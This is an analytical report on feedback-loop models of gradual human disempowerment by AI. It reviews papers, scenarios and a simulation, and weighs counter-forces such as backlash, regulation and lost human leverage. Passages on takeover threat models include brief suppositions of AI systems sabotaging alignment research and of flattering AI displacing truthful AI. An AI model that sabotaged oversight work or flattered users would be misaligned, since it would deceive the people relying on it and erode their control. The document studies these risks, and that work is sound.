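# Counter-forces missing from feedback maps of AI disempowerment

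## How feedback maps of AI disempowerment work

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over society through many small delegations of work and decisions to AI, rather than through a sudden takeover. For example, a bank might let a model approve loans, a ministry might let one draft regulations, and a newspaper might let one choose its front page. Each step can make sense on its own. The worry is that each step also makes the next more likely, until people have little say over their economy, state and culture, even though nobody intended this.

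Researchers and investors who share this worry have described it with feedback maps, which are diagrams, stories or equations showing causes whose effects feed back into them. Critics say the maps trace what speeds up delegation but leave out much of what might slow it down, such as angry voters, regulation after visible harms, liability costs, AI failures, falling wages, a preference for human-made things, and shortages of energy, computing power and capital. The maps differ more than this criticism suggests, and how fair it is depends on the map.

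### Reading a causal loop diagram

The usual notation is the causal loop diagram. It comes from system dynamics, a method that the engineer Jay Forrester developed at MIT from the 1950s on to simulate how companies, cities and economies change over time. The diagram consists of variables joined by arrows. A variable can be anything that rises and falls, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first helps to cause the second. A plus sign on the arrow means that the two move in the same direction, and a minus sign means that they move in opposite directions. A plus sign does not mean that the effect is good, and it can lead to a terrible outcome.

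Suppose a company begins to route its customers' phone calls to an AI system. Two loops might follow.

| Loop | Link | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| R1, "Out of practice" | AI's share of calls → practice that staff get | − |
| | practice → staff skill | + |
| | staff skill → AI's share of calls | − |
| B1, "Complaints" | AI's share of calls → botched calls | + |
| | botched calls → complaints (delay) | + |
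| | complaints → AI's share of calls | − |

In R1, when the AI's share of calls rises a little, staff take fewer calls, their skill declines, managers trust them with less, and the AI's share rises further. This is a reinforcing loop because the first change leads to more change in the same direction. In B1, a higher AI share leads to more botched calls and then more complaints, so managers give calls back to staff. That counteracts the original rise, which makes B1 a balancing loop.

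A quick way to classify a loop is to count its minus signs, as the University of Leeds' teaching page *Longer Feedback Loops* explains. An even number, including zero, makes the loop reinforcing, and an odd number makes it balancing (the page uses the older terms "positive" and "negative"). Each minus sign flips the direction of the change, so two cancel out. R1 has two minus signs and B1 has one. John Sterman, who directs MIT's system dynamics group, warns in The Systems Thinker's *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams—Part I* that people easily mislabel a sign or miscount, and recommends tracing a small change round the loop instead.

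Sterman also advises modellers to write down the goal of every balancing loop. In B1 the goal is the number of complaints that managers will tolerate. The loop pulls the AI's share towards the level that produces that number, which could be very high. If managers get used to more complaints, the share will settle even higher. So a balancing loop limits delegation without necessarily reversing it.

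Delays are the other thing to look for. In The Systems Thinker's *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams—Part II*, Sterman tells modellers to mark them with hash lines or the word "delay", and he includes delays in information as well as in construction. He also distinguishes actual conditions from what decision-makers perceive. Complaints at the call centre might take half a year to pile up, get past the people who would rather not report them, and change a contract. R1 keeps running during that time, so the staff may no longer be able to take the calls when managers want to hand them back.

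In this report, a counter-force is any pressure against further delegation to AI. It forms a balancing loop only if delegation itself strengthens it, as with complaints, which increase as more is delegated. A fixed law requiring a human on one call in five might still work well, but it doesn't form a balancing loop because its pressure is the same at any level of delegation.

A causal loop diagram doesn't show how strong each loop is, so the table above doesn't show whether R1 or B1 dominates. A system with ten reinforcing loops and one balancing loop can still stabilize if the balancing loop is strong and quick enough.

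### Economy, state and culture

The map that most later writers start from is the work of Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They first circulated the argument in January 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. It rests on six claims:

1. Economies, states and other large social systems serve human preferences fairly well at present, though nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
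2. Two things keep them in line: people steer them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on human labour and thought in order to run at all.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems can drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
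5. The systems depend on one another, so drift in one can worsen drift in the others.
6. If they drift far enough together, people could permanently lose the ability to influence their own future, which the authors count as an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. A government that needs workers to tax, clerks to run its offices and soldiers to obey orders has to keep many people reasonably content, whatever its constitution. If AI systems did the clerical work and AI companies paid most of the tax, that pressure would disappear even if the constitution stayed the same.

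Kulveit and colleagues describe the links between the systems in words: economic power shapes political decisions and cultural narratives, and cultural change alters how people vote and spend. Adding signs to their account gives loops like the following. In the loop between economy and state, a larger AI share of production lowers the share of income that people earn (−), lower incomes reduce their political weight (+), less weight means fewer rules that protect human roles (+), and fewer rules leave more room for AI in production (−). The two minus signs cancel, so the loop is reinforcing. In the loop between economy and culture, companies that profit from AI can pay for stories that make delegating to it seem normal, and people who find this normal buy more AI services. In the loop between culture and state, people who are comfortable with AI-made media vote for fewer limits on it, then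 see more of it and become more comfortable with it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the paper, singles out its treatment of culture for praise, though culture may seem unlike the other systems because nobody designs it and it has always changed. Cultures have historically had to keep their members economically productive, and so alive. If human labour were no longer needed, that constraint would disappear.

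### The displacement spiral

CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) brought the economic part of the story to a wide readership. Published for investors on 22 February, it is written as a market memo from June 2028, though CitriniResearch calls it a scenario, not a prediction. In the scenario, AI has done everything its backers hoped for, but American unemployment is 10.2% and share prices have fallen 38% from their peak.

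The engine is what the memo calls the "intelligence displacement spiral". It has five links:

- AI capability rises, so payrolls shrink (−).
- Smaller payrolls mean less household spending (+). The fall is out of proportion, because the top tenth of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending, and these are the people losing their jobs. In the scenario a 2% drop in white-collar employment takes 3 to 4% off discretionary spending. The drop comes late, since well-paid people live on savings for two or three quarters first.
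- Less spending squeezes companies' profit margins (+).
- Squeezed companies buy more AI to cut costs (−).
- More AI purchases pay for better AI (+), and the chain starts again.

The loop has two minus signs, so it is reinforcing. CitriniResearch calls it "a negative feedback loop with no natural brake", using "negative" to mean harmful. In system dynamics that phrase is close to a contradiction, because a negative loop acts as a brake. The slip is harmless in itself, but a reader who takes the phrase into a technical discussion will mistake a reinforcing loop for a balancing one.

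A second loop runs through finance. People who lose well-paid jobs struggle to pay their mortgages, and software companies that lose customers default on their loans. Lenders take losses and tighten credit, house and share prices fall, and households cut spending again. In the diagram, this is a second path from payrolls to spending, which speeds up the spiral and brings in the $13 trillion American mortgage market. In this account, interest-rate cuts could address the financial loop but would not affect the first one.

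The fourth link, from margins to AI purchases, is the doubtful one. Sterman advises that a link that could plausibly take either sign usually combines two separate paths, and that a modeller should draw both. Here, thin margins give a company a reason to cut costs with AI, but they also leave it less money to spend. The memo uses the link both ways: in 2026 record profits lead to more spending on computing power, and in 2027 shrinking margins do too. Drawn separately, the path through available money forms a balancing loop with a single minus sign, which is a candidate for the missing brake. In this loop, better AI leads to smaller payrolls, which weaken sales, leaving less money for AI and slowing its improvement.

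CitriniResearch argues that weak sales need not stop companies from buying more AI, because they can pay for it out of wages. In its example, a firm that spent $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI moves to $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget quadruples while its total costs fall from $105 million to $90 million. This reasoning works for a company that rents AI by the month, but it is less convincing for the companies that build data centres, which have to raise money years before the rent comes in.

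### From delegation to lost capacity

Governments would still exist during a spiral of this kind, and in principle they could use taxes, regulation or bans to end it. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that they would lose the ability to do so. "Policy myopia" is the habit of attending to visible crises at the expense of slow structural risks, and "post-AGI" means after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which is AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can.

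The chain begins with information systems that amplify whatever provokes the most outrage. Institutions then have to respond quickly and visibly. Human deliberation starts to seem slow and expensive, so they hand more decisions to AI. Officials who no longer make decisions lose the expertise and standing to make them, and eventually nobody can challenge what the AI systems recommend. Elections still take place, but legislators vote on options they can't assess.

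Sahoo writes the core of this as an equation. If C is an institution's capacity to contest AI recommendations this year, its capacity next year is

C × (1 − δD − αU)

where D is the share of decisions made without human deliberation, and U is 1 in a year when the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. The erosion rates δ and α are 0.08 and 0.09 a year. A second equation makes D rise with outrage and rise again as C falls. More delegation lowers capacity and lower capacity raises delegation, which is the call centre's R1 on the scale of a state. An institution that delegated everything and never used its own judgement would keep 83% of its capacity each year and lose half of it within four years.

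The term in brackets can never exceed one, so capacity can stay the same or shrink but never grow. Even if delegation stayed at a tenth and officials kept in constant practice, capacity would halve in about 86 years and keep falling towards zero. Sahoo varies the two rates and finds that the point of no return always arrives, after anything from 8 to 50 years. This result mostly restates the assumption that capacity cannot grow, though Sahoo takes it as a sign that the conclusion is robust. Real institutions hire and train people, and sometimes rebuild offices that they had let decay. If a growth rate g is added inside the brackets, capacity falls only while δD + αU is larger than g, so somebody would have to measure these rates to tell whether the loss is permanent. The paper itself reports that a full redesign of institutions puts capacity on a path to recovery, which the printed equation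 cannot produce.

The evidence for this mechanism is weak. Sahoo sorts American federal spending into prevention and crisis response, and finds that prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, in constant dollars, and didn't recover when the economy did. The paper also puts these sums at 86% and 52% of all federal spending, which can't be right, because the federal budget was trillions of dollars in both years. Taken at face value, the decline suggests that spending on crises displaces spending on prevention. But most of the decline happened before governments delegated much to AI, so it can't show how delegation affects governments.

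### What each map leaves out

A counter-force can be absent from a map, mentioned but given no effect, or considered and rejected. Critics tend to treat these cases as the same. The table's entry for Kulveit and colleagues is based on their six claims and their discussion of whether the systems can check one another.

| Counter-force | Kulveit and colleagues | CitriniResearch | Sahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
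| Political backlash | considered, rejected | mentioned, too slow | outrage speeds delegation up |
| Regulation | considered, rejected as an automatic check | mentioned, too slow | considered, delays the outcome |
| Liability costs | absent | absent | absent |
| AI failures | absent | absent | absent |
| Falling wages | absent | described, with no effect on hiring | absent |
| Demand for human work | only as consumer choice, which weakens | considered, rejected | human creation persists but loses visibility |
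| Energy and computing power | absent | shortages described, with no effect on AI | absent |
| Capital | absent | considered, rejected | absent |

It is only partly fair to say that Kulveit and colleagues omitted counter-forces. They discuss the hope that one system will keep another in check, as when a state restrains an economy, but reject it because such checks rely on the same human participation that delegation to AI removes. Critics can still dispute that reasoning.

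Despite the phrase "no natural brake," CitriniResearch considers several objections. New jobs followed earlier technologies, and cash machines led banks to open more branches and hire more tellers. But those jobs needed people, and AI improves at the tasks displaced workers would move to. Ordinary recessions correct themselves as inventories run down and interest rates fall, but in the scenario the cause is AI, which keeps getting better and cheaper. Human relationships offer little protection, and home buyers' agents, who used to earn 2.5 to 3% of the price, end up with less than 1%. Congress considers a tax on AI computing to fund payments to displaced workers, and protesters blockade the San Francisco offices of Anthropic and OpenAI for three weeks, but these responses come too late to matter within the scenario.

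The memo also mentions falling wages and physical scarcity, but attaches no arrow to either. Wages fall throughout, yet no company keeps people on because they have become cheaper. The reason may be that an AI agent at $200 a month replaces a product manager on $180,000 a year, whose pay would have to drop by almost 99% to compete. As for scarcity, one manufacturer has sold its entire output of power turbines until 2040, and a leading chipmaker runs its factories at more than 95% of capacity. The memo treats both as good news for suppliers, and neither makes AI slower or more expensive.

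Sahoo's model is the strangest case because public anger increases delegation. The anger creates a hurry that makes human judgement look too slow, whereas most people who expect a backlash think outrage would stop delegation. Sahoo also examines formal safeguards, including registers where people can contest AI decisions and guaranteed attention for high-impact problems. The paper finds that these only delay the point of no return, from 15–20 years away to 25–35, because people need working institutions to use them.

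None of the three maps includes liability or AI failures as a brake on disempowerment. Liability and failures are the most ordinary reasons for a company to keep a person in charge, and they can take effect without an election.

The method allows such loops. The 2026 post *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, from a team at the research programme AI Safety Camp, includes one in which growing AI capability causes harms, harms cause public grievance, and grievance leads to regulation that limits capability. This loop has one minus sign, so it counteracts growth in capability. The economy-and-state loop drawn from Kulveit and colleagues also runs through regulation, but it has two minus signs, so it reinforces itself. Both loops can operate at once, because as AI takes over more of the economy, people have more reason to demand regulation but less power to get it.

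There are three views about which effect wins. The first is that counter-forces fail along with human leverage, meaning ordinary people's ability to put pressure on firms and states by withholding labour, spending, taxes, votes or obedience. The second is that society will correct course, because people will feel the harms while they still have that leverage, and will use it. The third is that the outcome depends on relative speeds. In *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, growth in AI's reach levels off only if the gap between that reach and the limits on it turns into new limits faster than the growth accelerates.

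## The view that counter-forces fail along with human leverage

A threat to withhold work, money or obedience is only as strong as the other side's need for them. Some researchers think AI could remove almost all of that need. If they're right, adding the missing counter-forces to the maps would change little, because people would lose the means to resist through the same process that gave them a reason to.

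### What resistance depends on

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025 version) discusses strikes, boycotts, taxes, soldiers and revolt. In each case, the pressure comes from something a firm or state needs and only people have been able to provide.

| Pressure | Why it has worked | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | The firm loses output until staff return | AI systems carry on with the work |
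| Boycott | The firm needs households' money | The firm sells mainly to other firms and to the state |
| Refusing to pay tax | The state lives on its citizens' earnings | The state lives on taxes from AI companies |
| Refusing orders | Rulers need soldiers, police and officials | Automated forces and offices obey |
| Revolt | No state can watch and fight everyone | Surveillance and drones become cheap |

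Votes also depend on people's power to refuse, even though a voter withholds nothing. A government that loses an election leaves office partly because officials, judges and soldiers might stop obeying it if it stayed. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, a post on the AI-risk forum LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to coups. Anyone who wants to seize power has needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers who could refuse and officials who could stall. AI agents might do neither. According to the post, nobody designed this protection. Societies inherited it from a time when there was no other way to run an army or a ministry, so there may be no law that would preserve it.

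Delays in organising make the problem worse. Suppose machines take over a port's work at a steady rate over ten years, and *a* is the share they do. The dockers' grievance grows with *a*, because more of them have lost work, while the damage a strike can do shrinks as 1 − *a*. If the pressure on the port's owners is the product of the two, *a*(1 − *a*), it peaks at 0.25 when machines do half the work and then falls to zero. If the dockers take four years to organise over each round of job losses, the pressure peaks at only 0.09, in year seven. With the same delay, automation spread over twenty years would give a peak of 0.16.

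That calculation is rough, and leverage might not shrink so evenly. A port that has automated 95% of its work could still stop if the last twenty technicians walked out. However, the owners could afford to pay twenty technicians very well, and the technicians might not ask for anything on behalf of the dockers who had already gone.

A threat can matter even if no one carries it out. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a formal theory of why capitalism survives its crises, discusses a game developed by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. An elite sets the terms on which everyone else lives, and everyone else can accept them or revolt. The elite offers just enough that revolt isn't worthwhile, so the possibility of revolt shapes the terms even though no revolt happens. The theory isn't about AI, but it suggests what a loss of leverage would look like. If revolt became hopeless,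 the elite could offer less, and this might happen without a lost battle or failed strike.

In the same game, a promise that an elite makes while it is frightened isn't credible once the danger has passed, so people with temporary leverage try to turn it into something permanent, such as the vote or constitutional rights. These institutions could protect people after their leverage is gone, so the pessimistic view must also claim that the institutions would not last long without it.

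### Why one system may not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that people who lose influence over the economy could get it back through the state or the culture.

One argument for this view is that the economy and politics can influence each other without serving human values. Money affects politics whether or not the business that earned it does anyone any good. An automated company can lobby for permission to run a factory with nobody in it, through the same offices and with the same methods that a union uses to lobby for safer factories. These channels have often carried human wishes because people were at both ends. As AI produces more of the wealth and more of the arguments, the channels will carry whatever the AI-run parts of the economy reward.

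This alone shows only that a rescue isn't guaranteed. The same channel can carry a correction as easily as a distortion. For example, a state that still answered to its voters could restrain an economy that no longer needed them.

The second reason is that using one system to restrain another can shift the burden, a standard loop pattern in system dynamics in which a quick remedy weakens the capacity for a lasting one. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of redistribution. AI takes over most paid work, wages collapse, and the state taxes AI companies and sends the money to households. This solves the income problem but makes citizens dependent on the state when the state no longer depends on them.

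Suppose a worker pays $15,000 a year in tax before automation and receives a $40,000 payment from the state after it. Before automation, the worker's emigration or a long strike would have cost the treasury money, but if the same person emigrates afterwards, the treasury saves $40,000. People who could once put pressure on the state as workers, taxpayers and customers can now do so only as voters, and if their votes come to matter less, they have few other ways to influence it.

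Redistribution therefore belongs to two loops. In the first, which is balancing, lost earnings lead to payments (+), and payments make up for the lost earnings (−). In the second, lost earnings lead to payments (+), payments increase dependence on the state (+), dependence reduces leverage (−), leverage helps protect human jobs (+), and protected jobs reduce lost earnings (−). The second loop has two minus signs, so it is reinforcing. A map that showed only the first loop would make redistribution look like a complete answer.

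One objection to this view is that people who depend on the state can still have power while elections decide who governs. In many countries, retired people live largely on state payments and can't go on strike, yet politicians court them because they vote. But the state in those countries still needs the people who work, many of whom expect to draw a pension themselves, so the position of retired people is weak evidence about a country where hardly anybody works.

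*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that a state give each citizen a unique key to a portion of its computing power, which only that citizen could switch on or lease to others. Citizens would then have something to withhold again, much as workers can withhold labour. This is a better answer to Kulveit and colleagues than a cash payment, because it distributes bargaining power along with income. Its weakness is that the keys, unlike labour, come from the government. A state that could cancel the keys would have less to fear from citizens who refused to use them.

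The third reason is that the incentives to delegate to AI act on every system at once. A company uses AI to save wages, a ministry to clear its backlog, a newspaper to publish more, and a political party to win. So there may be no part of society with enough human control left to correct the others. For example, the loss of expertise that Sahoo describes would affect the regulators who are supposed to correct the economy.

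The incentives may act on every system, but at different speeds. A software company can replace a team in a month, but a country can't replace its courts that quickly, and the law might forbid it. Until the slower institutions change, they could still restrain the faster ones. Kulveit and colleagues consider limits on what AI may do, but treat them as "stopgaps". A limit holds only while somebody has the power and the will to enforce it, and competitors who ignore it gain an advantage.

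### When states and companies no longer need people's money

The argument so far is about systems drifting without anyone intending it. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, Drago and Laine (2025) ask instead why the people who run states and companies invest in anybody else. They answer that ordinary people bring in money as taxpayers, workers and customers, and can also threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting. A state that lives on its citizens' earnings has good reason to build schools and keep its courts honest, and a technology company that badly needs programmers offers them free meals and laundry.

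The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. A ruler who can sell oil doesn't need an educated public to tax. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect of the same kind. Oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, and people still have to pump it, guard it and administer the proceeds. AI keeps improving, and in their account it would eventually do that work too.

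This affects the demand for human work, one of the counter-forces that critics find missing from the maps. Most parents would probably rather have a human teacher for their children. But somebody has to pay for the school, and a state that earns nothing from educated workers has less reason to do so. Drago and Laine extend the point to anything that people buy with spare income. A preference for human-made things protects jobs only while the people who hold it have money to spend.

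*The Intelligence Curse* also suggests watching where states get their revenue. In 2022, the average state in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, got 11.5% of its revenue from taxes on companies. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75%. If AI pushed other countries' revenue towards that pattern, Drago and Laine would take it as evidence that the curse had begun. This is a useful test of whether a state still needs its citizens' money, but it can't show whether citizens have lost control of the state, since Norway is a democracy that spends its oil wealth on its people.

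Drago and Laine think Norway escaped the resource curse because it had a stable democracy and a competent civil service before anyone found oil there. They also accept that fear of revolt has led some oil monarchies, such as Oman, to build welfare states. But they have three objections to relying on that fear once AI can replace labour. The ruler would still have no economic reason to look after people. A ruler who had bought off the public could return to repression later, a credibility problem that also appears in *Crisis without Collapse*. And AI surveillance might detect nearly every conspiracy early, while autonomous drones could defeat the ones it missed.

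All of this assumes that powerful people and organisations eventually follow their incentives. Drago and Laine acknowledge that culture, law and habit can resist incentives for a long time, but they argue in the part of *The Intelligence Curse* about the social contract that competition erodes this resistance. A state that spends heavily on people who add nothing to its strength may fall behind one that spends the money on AI and weapons. Even so, they expect autocracies to succumb to the curse and think that democracy is probably necessary for escaping it. They therefore still give voting some power, provided that working institutions are in place before the money from AI arrives.

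Some people reply that AI could make everyone so rich that losing power would hardly matter. Drago and Laine agree that wealth would make the loss easier to bear, but they doubt that anybody should feel secure in an arrangement that others can end whenever they like. Wealth could also remove the motive to resist. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that studies global risks, the researcher Rose Hadshar described an America where elections continue and the candidate who offers the most generous handouts wins. Voters accept this because they are getting richer, while a small group of oligarchs decides on foreign policy and investment. People in the port example grew aggrieved as they lost their work, but voters in Hadshar's scenario might never do so, and there would then be no backlash to suppress.

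### Losing the capacity to respond

People could keep some leverage and still fail to use it, because they don't notice the problem or can't agree on what to do. *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) describes a general pattern of this kind, the disempowerment spiral, a feedback loop in which a threat weakens the capacity to respond to it. For example, a criminal gang taking over a city bribes the police and frightens witnesses, which makes its next bribes and threats more effective. Similarly, HIV attacks the immune system that would otherwise fight it. Raymond D is Raymond Douglas, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

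*Disempowerment spirals* divides the capacity to respond into three parts, and a backlash against AI would need all of them:

- **Reasoning** is noticing the problem and working out a remedy. A parliament needs people who can tell whether an AI system's budget forecast is wrong.
- **Coordination** is getting people to act together. Voters who each see different AI-made news may never agree on what has gone wrong.
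- **Implementation** is carrying the remedy out. A ministry that has dismissed its caseworkers can't take decisions back from a machine next month.

Strikes and tax revenue belong mostly to the last of these, but reasoning may fail earlier. *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a forum post about the 80,000 Hours article on the subject, raises the possibility that people could lose the ability to make sense of events fairly early, and would then lose every other contest too. The post reports that a search for concrete analysis of how this might happen turned up surprisingly little.

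Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt argue that the point of no return, or critical threshold, usually comes well before the victim has lost everything. It comes when people's remaining power, which may still be considerable, falls below the growing amount they would need to contain the threat. A country could therefore pass the threshold while most of its people have jobs, its elections are free and its unions are large, and anyone who looked only at how much influence people still had would not notice.

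The examples, though, are nearly all cases in which the spiral won or was winning. Most people who catch influenza recover and gain immunity to that strain, and some cities have got rid of their gangs. A threat can increase the capacity to fight it, and no one can tell from the definition in advance which kind of threat they face. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that they have no "tight argument" that the largest risks follow this pattern. They also think that an actor who responds early can often stop a spiral, so they recommend dealing with small problems quickly and strengthening the capacity to respond before anyone needs it.

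Sahoo draws a similar lesson for governments and recommends some intentional inefficiency to keep officials in practice. Constitutions would protect the budgets of agencies that work on prevention, and people would have to deliberate over certain important decisions even where an AI could make them faster. Such rules would also have to pass while there were still officials and voters capable of insisting on them.

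### A simulation of the race

None of these arguments gives a date, but *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* attempts one. LessWrong automatically rejected the post under a rule against work that a language model has generated, helped to write or edited. The post is still useful because it states its assumptions clearly enough for others to check.

The model, which readers can run as *AI Power Concentration*, simulates a race between the leading AI companies and the public's reaction to them. The companies begin with 8% of economic power and labour with 55%. The companies' share grows with their technical lead, their market share, and the value of the work that AI takes over. Unemployment makes the public aware of the problem after a delay, and awareness leads to laws after another delay. Lobbying grows with the companies' power and weakens laws after they pass,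 through exemptions, poor enforcement and officials who leave for jobs in the industry.

| Input | Default | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness lag | 1.5 years | the author's choice from a range of 1 to 3 years |
| Policy lag | 2.5 years | the author's choice; the examples given took 4 and 6 years |
| Effect of a law once passed | 0.50 | an estimate, between 0.4 for the EU's AI Act and 0.7 for strong American antitrust law |
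| Most that lobbying can cancel | 0.60 | an estimate from telecoms and finance, where the author puts it at 40 to 80% |
| Doubling time of AI capability | 7 months | measurements by the evaluator METR in March 2025 |
| Crisis threshold | 60% of economic power | the author's choice |

With these defaults, the chance to intervene ends in about 2027. The companies pass the crisis threshold in about 2031 if AI takes over jobs as fast as the author expects, and in about 2041 if it does so at the slower pace the author attributes to mainstream business opinion. At that point the net reaction is below 8% in every scenario. The author calls this the "reaction illusion" because governments would visibly pass laws that constrained almost nothing.

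The 8% comes from a simple formula:

net reaction = policy strength × (1 − share cancelled by lobbying)

Lobbying can cancel at most 60% of policy strength, so if the net reaction is below 8%, policy strength must be below 20% before lobbying (0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08). Most of the shortfall comes from laws that arrive late or do little. Even a complete ban on lobbying would leave the reaction below 20% in the crisis year, although the author presents lobbying as the key mechanism. The formula also can't give a negative result, although the author writes that the net reaction can turn negative.

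A larger gap is that the simulation doesn't test whether the loss of leverage makes backlash fail. The post argues at length that workers lose their bargaining power just as they become aware of the danger, and that this separates AI from the trusts that American governments broke up in the past. But in the model as described, labour's falling share of power doesn't reduce awareness or slow legislation. It is only an output, charted with a line marking where recovery becomes impossible. The simulation does show that slow laws can lose to fast companies even when leverage isn't taken into account.

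When the author varies each input by half in either direction, the date of the crisis moves most with the doubling time of AI capabilities and the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research, which is also an estimate. By November 2026, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months on its largely software tasks, roughly half the model's default. That would make the crisis come sooner in the model, though a longer task list for software agents doesn't translate directly into economic power.

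The model leaves out some things that could slow the companies down. It has no energy limits on computing power, treats the leading companies as more or less one bloc despite the rivalry between the United States and China, and assumes smooth growth. It also has no loop in which blatant lobbying provokes a campaign against lobbying. The author thinks this loop is real but probably too slow. The author estimates a 55 to 65% chance of a stable autocracy or something like it within twenty years.

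The post also lists developments that would substantially lower that estimate. Major countries could pass serious restrictions on lobbying and political donations before 2027, or a court or regulator could break up a leading AI company before it dominates its market. Experts could agree that machines won't replace most manual workers for more than fifteen years, which would leave those workers able to strike. The split between America and China could harden enough to keep each country's companies below 40% of the world's AI capability. A shortage of energy could also slow the growth of computing power within three to five years, even if ordinary people had no leverage left.

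## The view that society will correct course

Automation can take away people's power to strike without taking away their property, their votes or their ability to see what is happening. Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups might use AI to seize power, gives this as a reason for optimism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He thinks people would keep more power than the paper suggests, and that a problem that developed slowly would give them time to use it.

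### Income without wages

Davidson accepts that human labour may lose all its value. But somebody would still own the land, factories and computers, and would earn a great deal from them. If AI systems receive no pay, all that income goes to human owners. The owners wouldn't need to be clever investors, because AI could invest for them, as venture capitalists invest other people's money today.

If AI systems earned wages, people could copy them as quickly as they could add computers. Competition between the copies might then push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving most income with the owners of capital. If AI pay stayed high, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the money to people. Davidson also doubts that competition would force anyone to let AI systems own property. A person who tells an AI system to make as much money as possible, and never checks on it,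 can compete just as hard as a system that keeps its earnings.

Davidson's argument about culture depends on the view that society will correct course. AI may produce most news and entertainment, but people with money would still decide what sells. Some would get hooked on content that harms them, as already happens on TikTok. They would visibly do badly and lose status, while people who chose better would do well and attract imitators. Davidson doesn't consider this argument conclusive, and it doesn't address the case where nearly everyone consumes the same harmful content, which would leave few flourishing people to imitate.

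### Time to respond

Davidson suggests leaving much of the work on gradual disempowerment until later, because he expects people to understand the problem much better once it has begun and to have powerful AI to help them respond. Gradual disempowerment would unfold over years and needs no plotter, whereas a coup or an AI takeover may be too late to stop by the time people notice it, and powerful people or machines would be fighting to complete it.

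The incentive to act should also grow with the harm. If even presidents and chief executives were losing control, they would all want to stop it. In this balancing loop, greater disempowerment gives people more reason to act (+), which leads to more corrective action (+), which reduces disempowerment (−). Davidson thinks the necessary cooperation would be fairly easy, because a few countries and companies lead in AI and perhaps dozens of people control them. Those people would deal with one another repeatedly, so each could punish the others for breaking an agreement. They could also ask truthful AI advisers where their rivalry was heading.

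That argument assumes AI is aligned, meaning that it pursues the aims people give it. Gradual disempowerment is most distinctive as a risk if AI is slightly misaligned for a long time, so that it serves people badly but doesn't try to seize power. Davidson doubts that this would last, because companies could put millions of AIs to work on alignment research, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. If these AIs were aligned enough to make progress, they could build better-aligned successors that would make more. If they sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover rather than gradual disempowerment.

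Davidson also tries to argue the opposite case. He imagines a future with about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, companies stop selling AI that tells unwelcome truths, and people adopt ideologies that make the loss of control seem harmless. Agreements between countries fail because neither side will let the other's AI inspect its own. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but he still thinks such large changes are unlikely. One reason is that culture often changes because older generations die, which he doesn't expect to happen in this future.

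### Whose power survives

Most of these arguments protect people who already own capital or hold office. Davidson acknowledges that by default only a small fraction of people would own the assets that matter, and economic power would probably become very concentrated. He also accepts that a state could lose its incentive to look after citizens whose labour it didn't need. But he disputes that everyone would lose power. He guesses that if alignment were solved, that outcome would be about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

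This may be little comfort to people who own no shares. It also weakens the claim that the incentive to act grows with the harm. If a few owners stay in control, the people with the most reason to change things have little power to do so, and the owners may prefer things as they are.

Davidson sketches a remedy in which the state would tax AI and give everyone a sum of money. The law would require people to invest it and spend only the returns. At a 5% return, each person would need $800,000 to receive $40,000 a year. Unlike an annual payment, the fund wouldn't depend on the government agreeing to pay every year. But somebody would have to persuade the government to create it, presumably while voters still had influence.

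### Kulveit's reply

Jan Kulveit, the original paper's lead author, replied in the comments on Davidson's post. He took the economic argument to be roughly that everyone owns index funds, which hold small stakes in many companies, and that states tax AI. His first objection was that it is hard to build a fund that tracks an economy during radical technological change. A fund that held today's largest companies could miss the ones that came to own most of the wealth.

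Kulveit also objects that share ownership and redistribution both depend on the state, which may itself stop serving people. Shares are worth having only while a state enforces their owners' rights, and redistribution works only while the state collects taxes and pays people. Kulveit adds that money can be collected in somebody's name without that person controlling it. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax office, descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the 13th century. The king once had a large say in the charges and could spend the proceeds, but has since lost both powers.

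Davidson answered that property already depends completely on the state. Another commenter pointed out that wages limit the damage from a theft, because a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. The same commenter noted that most Americans and Canadians could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Someone later replied that such restrictions favour the few people allowed to invest, which returns to Davidson's own concession.

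Kulveit argued that customers' preferences come largely from the culture around them, so anyone who produces most of that culture can change what people want. He gave the example of anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan, whose owners have little money but influence right-wing debate on American Twitter and even influence Elon Musk. Davidson replied that people would own the AI systems that made culture, but this answers Kulveit only if the owners care about more than sales.

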